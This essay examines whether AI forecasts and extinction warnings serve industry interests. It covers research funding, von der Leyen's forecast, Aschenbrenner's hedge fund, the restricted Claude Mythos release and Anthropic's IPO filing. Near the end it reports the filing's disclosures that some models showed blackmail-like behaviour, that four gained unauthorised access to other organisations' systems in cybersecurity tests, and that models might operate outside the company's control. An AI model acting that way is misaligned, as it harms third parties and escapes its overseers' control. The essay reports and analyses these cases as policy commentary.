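Scientists could act as a check on founders' forecasts, but industry pays for much of their work. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's growing share in a 2023 article in *Science*.

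| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| New AI PhDs who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | about 70% (2020) |
| Largest AI models built by industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |

University researchers take company money too. A 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that large technology companies had funded more than half of the AI faculty at four leading universities whose funding they could trace. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and her colleagues read 100 highly cited machine-learning papers and found that only 1 percent discussed possible harms.

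Industry money has very probably changed what researchers study. Few universities can afford to train the largest models, so researchers who want to work on them have to join a company or borrow its equipment. It's less clear that the money changes what researchers claim. Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that it does. She describes a "novelty trap", a term she takes from an earlier writer, in which funders want quick results, so researchers exaggerate how fast and original their work is and play down doubts about safety and reliability. She also blames researchers' own habits, such as testing systems on artificial benchmarks and describing a high score as "understanding".

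The mechanism Thais describes is plausible, but her examples vary in strength. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, cheated on an image-recognition test in 2015 and advertised the result, which is a clear case of misconduct driven by marketing. Thais objects to researchers calling DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero "superhuman", pointing out that people built it, but the word was accurate because the program played better than any human. She also quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying in 2017 that self-driving cars were possible "right now". He was wrong about the date, though driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Many other AI forecasts could prove years too early but right about the direction.

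Medicine has better evidence on this question. A large review of drug and device studies found that those paid for by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. Thais doesn't attempt a similar comparison for AI, which would mean checking whether industry-funded papers make bolder claims than other papers with the same results.

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue that even critics help spread the story. In 2023, academics seeking grants and charities seeking donations suddenly had to present their work as contributing to AI or criticising it. Foundations and government agencies, afraid of being left behind, changed what they funded. The researchers argue that everyone who debates what AI is or will become makes it seem more important, and draws attention away from who owns the data centres and who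 profits from them. They compare this to the dot-com boom, when academics, consultants and journalists spread the idea of a "new economy".

Their point about grants is convincing, and anyone could check it by counting how many applications mentioned AI before and after ChatGPT's release. The larger claim is hard to test because, if both praise and criticism spread the story, it's unclear what evidence could count against it. In that case, critics who wanted to avoid helping the industry could do little except discuss ownership instead.

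### Philanthropy

Some people who fund research on the dangers of AI also own stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, while its charity, the FTX Future Fund, funded AI research.

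Open Philanthropy paid for much of the early work on explosive growth, including Davidson's report and the paper by Erdil and Besiroglu. Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. So when a founder's forecast of very fast growth agrees with a foundation's research, both might come from the same small group.

The money clearly influenced which papers exist, but there's little sign that it determined their conclusions. Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu gave odds of explosive growth that were cautious by the standards of an investor pitch. Open Philanthropy made the risks of AI a priority several years before Anthropic existed, which also counts against a simple financial motive. In 2023 Tallinn signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and a pause would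 have been inconvenient for a company he partly owned. A financial stake could still make donors slower to change their minds, so they would be wise to let people without a stake choose the grants.

Philanthropic money also reaches government. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute, funded largely by Open Philanthropy, was paying for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. This offers more opportunity for influence than a meeting, since such staff advise on legislation every day, but paying their salaries doesn't determine what advice they give or whether anyone takes it.

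### Von der Leyen's forecast

Unusually, the European Commission disclosed the source of a claim about AI by its president, Ursula von der Leyen. In a speech on the EU budget in May 2025, she said people used to think AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a post on a personal blog, reproduces a letter of protest from scientists. The signatories say the Commission revealed, after a lengthy process, that von der Leyen had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman.

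The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published the letter on November 10 with 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later it had more than 200, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). The signatories described the executives' forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and asked von der Leyen to retract hers. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission wasn't predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that plans should cover several scenarios.

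That reply makes a more modest and better supported claim than the speech did. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. A speechwriter could therefore have defended both "around 2050" and "faster than expected" without quoting any executive. The survey didn't support "next year", since the researchers gave only a 10 percent chance by 2027. The executives didn't all expect it that soon either. Amodei had written in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, but Huang had said in March 2024 that AI would pass human tests within five years.

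The forecast has held up better than its critics expected, because matching human reasoning is easier than beating people at everything and models improved very quickly in 2026. It still isn't good practice for a government to take a forecast date from people who sell the product when it could have asked its own scientists.

The disclosure is strong evidence that executives influenced one sentence in a speech, but the evidence that the forecast changed policy is much weaker. Kris Shrishak, a signatory who works at the Irish Council, told RTÉ that promoting hype could lead the Commission to propose harmful policies and waste public money. Belsunces Gonçalves connects the episode to the €200 billion that the EU was mobilising for AI in 2025, and to its plans to loosen digital rules. However, von der Leyen had announced the €200 billion at a Paris summit in February, three months before the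 speech. She may have believed the forecast by then, but she could also have wanted the money for other reasons, such as keeping up with American and Chinese companies.

Ursula von der Leyen's later position complicates the critics' account. In September 2026 she backed a slowdown, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, reports that the EU will convene AI laboratories to discuss how public authorities can help them "pace the frontier". Her support for a slowdown is easier to explain if she believed AI was advancing very fast than if she was merely repeating a sales pitch. The companies would still take part in the discussions, though, so they would keep their access to policymakers with or without a slowdown.

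### Washington and the word "super intelligence"

In the United States, some investors have joined the government. At the start of his second term, President Trump made David Sacks, a venture capitalist, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and appointed Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as a policy adviser. In July 2025, Sacks and two other officials signed the introduction to the government's AI Action Plan. They promised "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once".

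This is better evidence of influence than a meeting or a donation, because a venture capitalist helped present the policy and it contains a growth narrative. But Sacks accepted only part of the story. In August 2025 he argued publicly that forecasts of a rapid leap to superintelligence had been wrong, and he welcomed the prospect of several competing companies making steadier progress. Investors can evidently promote enormous growth while rejecting the claim that AGI is imminent, which critics regard as central to the pitch. AI companies and their backers also spend heavily on elections, which gives them another way to reach officials.

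In September 2026, Trump ordered officials to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Companies had already found the term useful. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no product, at $32 billion in April 2025, and Meta gave the name to its AI division that summer. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the term famous in 2014 with a book about the dangers of superintelligence, so people can use it without a financial motive. The order doesn't show who, if anyone, persuaded Trump. Officials now have to use a term for a predicted technology to describe systems that nobody would otherwise have called superintelligent.

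### Venture capital and the military

The military is a useful comparison because the people repeating the story there are also the customers. In *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling*, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that venture capital is changing military norms about how armed forces should buy and use weapons. "Blitzscaling" is a Silicon Valley term for growing as fast as possible, even wastefully, before competitors can. She argues that investors bring the same priorities to defence, so speed and scale start to seem like military virtues and careful procurement like an obstacle.

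Investors and technology companies have personal ties to government. Trae Stephens, a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, worked on Trump's defence transition team after the 2016 election and then co-founded Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including one each from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI.

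Palantir, a data-analysis company with early venture backing, changed what the Army bought, though it did so with a legal argument that had little to do with a story about the future. In 2016 it sued the Army for refusing to consider its software for an intelligence system. It won by invoking a 1994 law that requires agencies to consider commercial products, and in 2019 the Army chose it for a contract worth up to about $800 million.

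Schwarz's argument is an interpretation of how investors and officials think, so it is better at showing that their values have become similar than at showing why. The war in Ukraine is a strong rival explanation. Officers who saw cheap drones destroy expensive tanks had good reason to want new weapons quickly, whatever investors told them. Looking at countries with few venture-backed arms companies could separate the two explanations. If their armed forces adopted the same language of speed and disruption after 2022, the war probably explains more than investors' influence does.

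### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's career covers nearly all of these routes. He worked at the FTX Future Fund, then joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. He attributed the firing to a memo he had written about the company's poor security. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI was close, that superintelligence would follow, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

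Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, launched a hedge fund at the same time as his viral AI forecast and gave it the same name, according to Goldman (2025). Its first backers included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Aschenbrenner had earlier written for *Works in Progress*, a magazine that Stripe funds. To coincide with the launch, he gave a four-hour interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which he said that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x".

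Aschenbrenner's hedge fund can trade shares every day and doesn't need one start-up to pay for all its failures, so venture arithmetic doesn't explain this case. He told one investor that AGI would affect the whole economy, and only the largest public markets would let him profit fully from it. He bought shares in chipmakers and power companies and bet against businesses he expected AI to hurt. In October 2025 he managed more than $1.5 billion.

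*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner's fund grew to $45 billion and nearly collapsed in July 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal, it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. At three borrowed dollars, a 25 percent fall in the shares a fund holds wipes out its own money, and some memory-chip shares fell by 30 percent as traders worried that spending on AI wasn't producing clear returns. Banks demanded more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold shares to provide it, which pushed prices down further, and then sold most of his public holdings to the hedge fund Citadel at more than 10 percent below their market value.

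The fund lost 67 percent that month and had about $10 billion left, which implies it held roughly $30 billion at the start of July. The $45 billion therefore probably includes borrowed money or describes an earlier peak. The fund was still up 80 percent for the year, so it must have multiplied its investors' money almost 5.5 times in the first six months. Figures through September in BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) imply nearly the same multiple. The fund also kept a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*.

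These losses are little evidence of whether the essay was right, because an investor can be correct about a technology and still go broke by borrowing too much before prices catch up. They do suggest that Aschenbrenner was sincere. A spokesperson told Goldman that he had almost all his wealth in the fund, and someone who privately doubted the forecast would have been foolish to borrow so heavily to bet on it. He had also written about economic growth and existential risk as a student, long before he had a fund to promote. This fits the selection claim, that investors back people who already believe the story, better than the claim that he exaggerated to raise money.

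Some former colleagues judge him more harshly. Several safety researchers told Goldman he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. One former OpenAI researcher thought he either had stopped worrying about existential risk or was being "disingenuous". Others said many people agreed with his arguments but disapproved of using them to raise money, even if the forecasts were justified. But Sholto Douglas, a friend who works at Anthropic, described the fund as a way to earn credibility by risking money on a prediction.

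The evidence of the essay's influence is strongest among investors. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025 and AI shares fell, a large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." Officials in Washington also passed the essay around, but Goldman doesn't identify a decision that it changed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, worried that people who already wanted a race with China would use the essay to justify one. If that happened, the essay gave officials better arguments for a policy they had chosen for other reasons.

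### Whether people simply find it convincing

Many people may repeat these forecasts because they have read the arguments and think they're right. Aaronson's first reaction to Aschenbrenner's essay was "Oh man, another one", but after reading it he called it one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories and that Aschenbrenner had presented them well.

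The best evidence for this view is *AI 2027*, a forecast that spread without a fund behind it. Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published it in April 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI automates its own development and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. The month after the forecast was published, Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, said he had read it. So a forecast of imminent superintelligence can reach the top of government even when the forecaster was willing to give up money to speak freely.

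Money can also help sincere beliefs spread, because investors and donors affect which forecasters can afford to write full-time and which own a podcast, and audiences judge the arguments they hear. Agreement among those forecasters can persuade people even when their views aren't independent. Aschenbrenner shared an office with Patel, once lived with Douglas, and held happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 he was about to marry Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff, whom he had met at the FTX Future Fund. An official who read the essay, heard the podcast and quoted Amodei might reasonably think that three people had reached the same conclusion separately. Forecasts of early AGI from researchers outside that circle are therefore better evidence than another forecast from within it, but the 2023 survey suggests that most researchers at the time expected AGI considerably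 later.

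## Whether warnings of danger help to sell AI

Aschenbrenner's essay and *AI 2027* were warnings as well as forecasts, and AI companies publish many warnings of their own. Some critics think these warnings help the companies by attracting investors, because a product that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. They also think the warnings distract legislators, who may worry about machines that might kill everyone and neglect the ones that already misjudge job applicants or copy the work of writers without payment. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a warning might excite investors but also frighten legislators into regulating all AI, including the systems that already cause harm.

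### Danger as advertising

The idea that warnings can help sell a technology is older than ChatGPT. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and turns them into fears. His examples included writers who accused social media companies of controlling their users' minds, which was far more than anyone had shown the companies could do. These accusations gave advertisers who believed them a new reason to buy advertisements. Vinsel mostly blamed the critics, who gain attention and grants this way.

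The AI Now Institute applies the idea to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. It argues that warnings about extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful, which encourages people to adopt them and governments to race China to develop them. The institute calls this a Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made it famous. The claim is about the effect of the warnings, so it could be true even if everyone who gives them is sincere.

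*The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) compares two stories about AI that were competing in September 2026. President Trump was describing AI as an instrument of American power that no "globalist scheme" should restrain. The heads of AI companies were saying that AI might exterminate humanity. Merchant thinks the extinction story was winning, and that it left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". In his account, the danger must be dealt with, and doing so will create companies worth trillions of dollars.

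A warning of danger can raise an AI company's valuation even if it makes government intervention seem more likely. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 5 percent chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing, so she values it at $500 billion. A frightening demonstration convinces her that the chance is 10 percent. It also makes her think that, if the company succeeds, there is a 20 percent chance that the government will seize the technology or ban its sale. She now values the company at $800 billion. The demonstration would have lowered her valuation only if she had thought a seizure or ban was more than 50 percent likely.

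The risk of extinction hardly affects an investor's decision to buy AI shares. If everyone dies, her bonds and her house are worthless too, so the possibility gives her no reason to own those instead. A lawsuit or a ban would hurt her AI shares but not her other investments, so she has to take those risks into account. A company could therefore talk to investors about the end of the world without losing much investment.

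The argument that warnings of danger work as advertising is much stronger for warnings about misuse than for warnings about loss of control, though critics often treat the two alike. A bank's security team would pay for a model that can break into the bank, so a warning about hackers describes a useful ability. But a model that resists being shut down is defective, and companies don't usually advertise defects in their products.

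### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

The critics' best example is a warning about misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

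Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a specialist in testing safety-critical systems, objected that Anthropic had made dramatic claims without publishing what outsiders needed to check them. She wanted to know, for example, how often the model raised false alarms and how it compared with the tools security engineers already use. The objection is strong because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives. Even a company that sincerely feared its model could have published a false-alarm rate without helping attackers.

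OpenAI set a precedent in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. The decision brought the model far more press coverage than an ordinary release would have. OpenAI published the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Mythos turned out to be more formidable than GPT-2. The British government's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, which it did in some of its attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do against a guarded one. But this outside test did support the central claim that the model was unusually good at hacking.

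It is harder to say whether the restriction was also good marketing. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled in the three months around the announcement, but its revenue was also rising very fast. A company normally loses sales by withholding a product, which would suggest that the fear was sincere. However, Anthropic may have lost few sales, because it was short of computing power. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company has since admitted underestimating how much it would need. The restricted release could have been a sensible precaution that also helped Anthropic manage the shortage and improved its image.

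### What people who give warnings reply

Many people who warn about AI don't profit from it, and some have given up money or a job to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports.

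Anthropic's response to Coxon is useful evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction sell shares. The company was about to list and should have welcomed the publicity if such warnings attracted investors, but it pointed to its safeguards, its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. Business journalists also treated the warning as a problem for the listing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and included a satirical list of disclosures for the company's lawyers.

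Some people who hear a warning conclude that the company is the problem. The computer scientist Cal Newport answered the September warnings in an essay called *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. He explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out, and he doesn't think such agents are necessarily dangerous. A reader who concludes from a warning that a company is reckless or confused probably won't be more eager to buy its shares.

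The warnings are also older than the companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he began working on AI's risks in 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. The paper he links to, which he co-wrote while at Google, discusses accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. It is weak evidence that he already feared extinction, but better evidence that he was interested in safety before he had a company to promote. OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 said in a single sentence that AI could bring enormous benefits and enormous damage. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no shares to sell, though it wanted donors and staff.

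These replies are good answers to the charge that companies invented the danger to raise money, but they don't answer the AI Now Institute's argument, which is about the effects of the warnings. Even a sincere warning can apparently persuade people to build what it warns against. The best evidence comes from Altman, who wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning that AI could kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to Altman, Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him, but DeepMind's founders did meet an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky had helped to create.

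Warnings of danger mainly influenced founders, early funders and researchers, who read about a dangerous technology and decided that they should be the ones to build it. Most critics describe a different route, in which public fear leads investors to bid up shares. The warnings also mattered most when AGI was obscure. By 2026 investors could look at Anthropic's revenue, and they had much less need for warnings to convince them that AI was powerful.

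Warnings also invite regulation, which companies usually dislike. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) told the public in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He acknowledged that Anthropic's advocacy had already brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the company that proposes them. The last accusation weakens the argument that inviting regulation goes against a company's interests, because a market leader could benefit from a slowdown that also binds its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is sincere. He objects to leaving the industry to police itself, and that objection would hold even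 if every warning were true.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

The distraction argument is about attention rather than money. James O'Sullivan, who teaches at University College Cork, made a strong version of it in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025. He argues that predictions of superintelligence are a way to exercise power in the present. He says they make the people who build AI look like the only ones qualified to control it, and make surveillance, exploited labour and the concentration of wealth seem minor compared with human survival.

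The AI Now Institute adds that the focus on AGI changes who counts as an expert. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought against facial recognition in schools. Both groups know a great deal about these uses of AI but have no special standing in a debate about superintelligence. The institute also thinks talk of existential risk has reduced policy to a choice between speeding up and slowing down, which leaves out what AI should be for and who should decide.

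*AGI Hype*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, turns the argument into a table of how the AI industry fares in four situations.

| | Laws aimed at today's AI | Laws aimed at AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Unclear | Unclear |
| AGI doesn't arrive | Bad for the industry | Good for the industry |

If AGI arrives, the economy changes so much that nobody can say which laws would have suited AI companies. If it doesn't, laws aimed at AGI let them profit from ordinary AI with few restrictions. The industry therefore has reason to prefer that legislators focus on AGI, however likely AGI is.

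The conclusion follows only if laws aimed at AGI place no burden on companies before AGI arrives. But a limit on training runs or a duty to admit outside inspectors would burden them heavily as soon as it took effect. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a Californian bill about catastrophic harms, which they would be unlikely to do if such laws were the best option for the industry. However, the duties that Anthropic (2026) proposed for developers in June 2026 fit the table better. They would cover "a defined set of catastrophic risks", including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a government agency would have the power to act on the results. A company could fulfil all of them and still face no new rule about copyright or biased hiring software.

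Readers of the post raised a more basic objection, that a company's incentives have no bearing on whether AGI is close. Someone who ignores the danger because Altman gains from talking about it would be making a serious mistake if the danger were real. One reader also suggested that present harms arise in much the same way as the feared ones, so rules about present harms might help prevent disaster. The post's author agreed that nobody should dismiss the risks, but said legislators should weigh research from the whole field rather than rely on the industry's forecasts. That seems right, and it resolves most of the original dispute.

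### The survey experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how much various risks worried them.

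The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. If the distraction argument held for ordinary readers, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. The increased concern about catastrophe shows that participants took the headlines in, so inattention does not explain why their other concerns didn't fall. In every group, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

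An experiment of this size could still miss a small effect. A comparison between two groups of 900 people, for example, will usually detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. If answers typically fall about one point from the average, that is a little over a tenth of a point. Given these results, a large loss of concern is very unlikely, but a tiny one remains possible. The experiments also tested brief exposure to headlines, and years of coverage could have a different effect.

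Erich Grunewald, who works on AI policy, had already looked for a longer-term effect in his 2023 essay *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*. It's one of the better replies from the safety side because it looks for evidence instead of defending anyone's motives. Extinction became a common news topic in spring 2023, so he examined what happened afterwards to policy, web searches, the social media followings of people who campaign on present harms, and their organisations' funding. He found no sign that any of these had suffered, but he had less than a year of data, and they might have grown faster without the competition for attention.

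Both studies are more convincing about the public than about legislators. Although people can worry about two things at once, committees have limited time for hearings, and governments can't spend the same money on institutes for different kinds of risk. When Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, more than a hundred civil society groups, trade unions and experts signed a letter calling it a missed opportunity. They complained that it had shut out the people most affected by AI in favour of a few companies and speculative risks. The summit's agenda did concentrate on the most advanced models.

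The laws of the period addressed a wider range of harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination and workers' rights as well as biological weapons. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has rules for AI in hiring and policing as well as for the most powerful models. Evidently, extinction can dominate the discussion at a summit while legislation still addresses other harms. To settle whether warnings of catastrophe distract legislators from present harms, one would have to find bills on present harms that lost their place on the agenda to bills on catastrophe. Critics have mostly cited speeches and summits instead.

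### What Anthropic told the public and investors

Anthropic's stock market listing gave a rare chance to compare what one company told two audiences about danger. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science (how to make models do what people intend). In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to list, he publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds above 10 percent within the decade, though he said the risk from current models was low. The prospectus followed in October.

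Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in the prospectus, the section in which a company lists what could hurt its shareholders, compared with 15,600 for Meta, and calls them the wildest in the history of stock market listings. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that they fill 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250. Length is a poor measure of danger, however, since the next longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, belonged to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

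Mowshowitz read the same filing and concluded that Anthropic was playing the danger down "quite a lot". He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and even understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. His reading is compatible with Mills's, because she compares the filing with other companies' filings and he compares it with what Anthropic's own people believe.

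The filing's wording supports Mowshowitz on extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern the company acknowledges exists even "within our organization". This is much weaker than "we really do earnestly believe". Nolan also notes that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent, but the passages from the filing that she, Mills and Ortutay quote give no odds.

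| Subject | To the public | In the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hubinger: AI "could kill all humans", with odds above 10 percent | Some people, including some inside the company, have this concern |
| Alignment | Hubinger: no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" | The company's ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
| Speed | Amodei: developers must slow down | Safety measures may not keep up, which could harm the business |

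Anthropic was blunter about its existing models. It told investors that they write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so misbehaviour could damage later models or leave some operating outside its control. It said some models had shown behaviour resembling blackmail, and that four had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A company that wanted to hide danger from investors would have left out much of this if it could.

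Anthropic probably couldn't have left the warnings out of its IPO filing. American law requires a company to disclose what makes its shares risky, and shareholders can sue over what it omits. The tone is flat partly because a risk factor has to say how something could hurt the investment. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. His complaint is fair, but it applies to prospectuses in general, since an oil company's also treats a spill mainly as a cost.

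The table also compares unlike speakers. Hubinger was giving his own opinion online, while a prospectus is signed by the company's officers and directors. Amodei's public essays are a closer match for the prospectus, and they are more hopeful than Hubinger's comments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes powerful AI as a rite of passage that "will test who we are as a species". *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, quotes him as wanting to "jolt people awake" while thinking that "our odds are good". A critic there finds it suspicious that he describes the threat as a country of 50 million geniuses, which humanity could plausibly handle, when far larger numbers of far faster minds might follow. So some safety advocates think he plays down the danger in his public writing too.

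Anthropic's IPO filing also lists its safety positions as a risk to shareholders. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the company's positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company says it could face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment over government contracts and staff visas. It also says it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

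The simplest advertising theory is that danger impresses investors. If that were right, Anthropic would be expected to describe the danger at least as vividly to investors as to the public. Instead, the founders' letter to prospective shareholders says only that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good", and the extinction warning appears among the legal disclosures. The political risk also counts against this theory, because a sales pitch that provokes the president can hurt the company. However, Anthropic's largest political setback so far came when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute is little evidence of how much political harm comes from warning of extinction.

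The State of AI, a news site, offers a better theory. It argues that existential risk was for years "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart as more cautious than its competitors. On this view, the warnings advertise Anthropic's character more than its product's power, and they are likely to be toned down once they carry legal consequences. The filing fits that prediction. The founders' letter also says Anthropic exists in large part to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", so the pitch still includes danger as a problem the company offers to solve.

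The filing would read nearly the same if the warnings were sincere, because people who feared extinction would still hand their draft to lawyers, who would still remove the odds and change "we believe" to a concern that exists. Behaviour in the weeks before the listing might separate the two theories, since frightening talk could do the most damage to the share price then. If the warnings were only a brand, Anthropic's leaders should have gone quiet by September. Instead Hubinger gave his odds, and Amodei published his call to slow down and warned that within a year AI might be able to run a swarm of agents that took over the internet. This is only moderate evidence of sincerity, because a slowdown might also have protected Anthropic's lead.

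Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that a later amendment, dated November 2, added the risk that Anthropic might "imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", the point at which its safety policy calls for extra precautions. Safety researchers have feared this development for decades, because models that speed up their own improvement could improve faster than anyone can check them. But Anthropic's business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it, depends on the same development, so an investor could take the new risk factor as good news.

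Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17 percent higher that day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The warnings didn't scare buyers away. It's much less likely that the warnings attracted them, because the prospectus also reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier.

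## How pressure for growth acts on safety commitments and regulation

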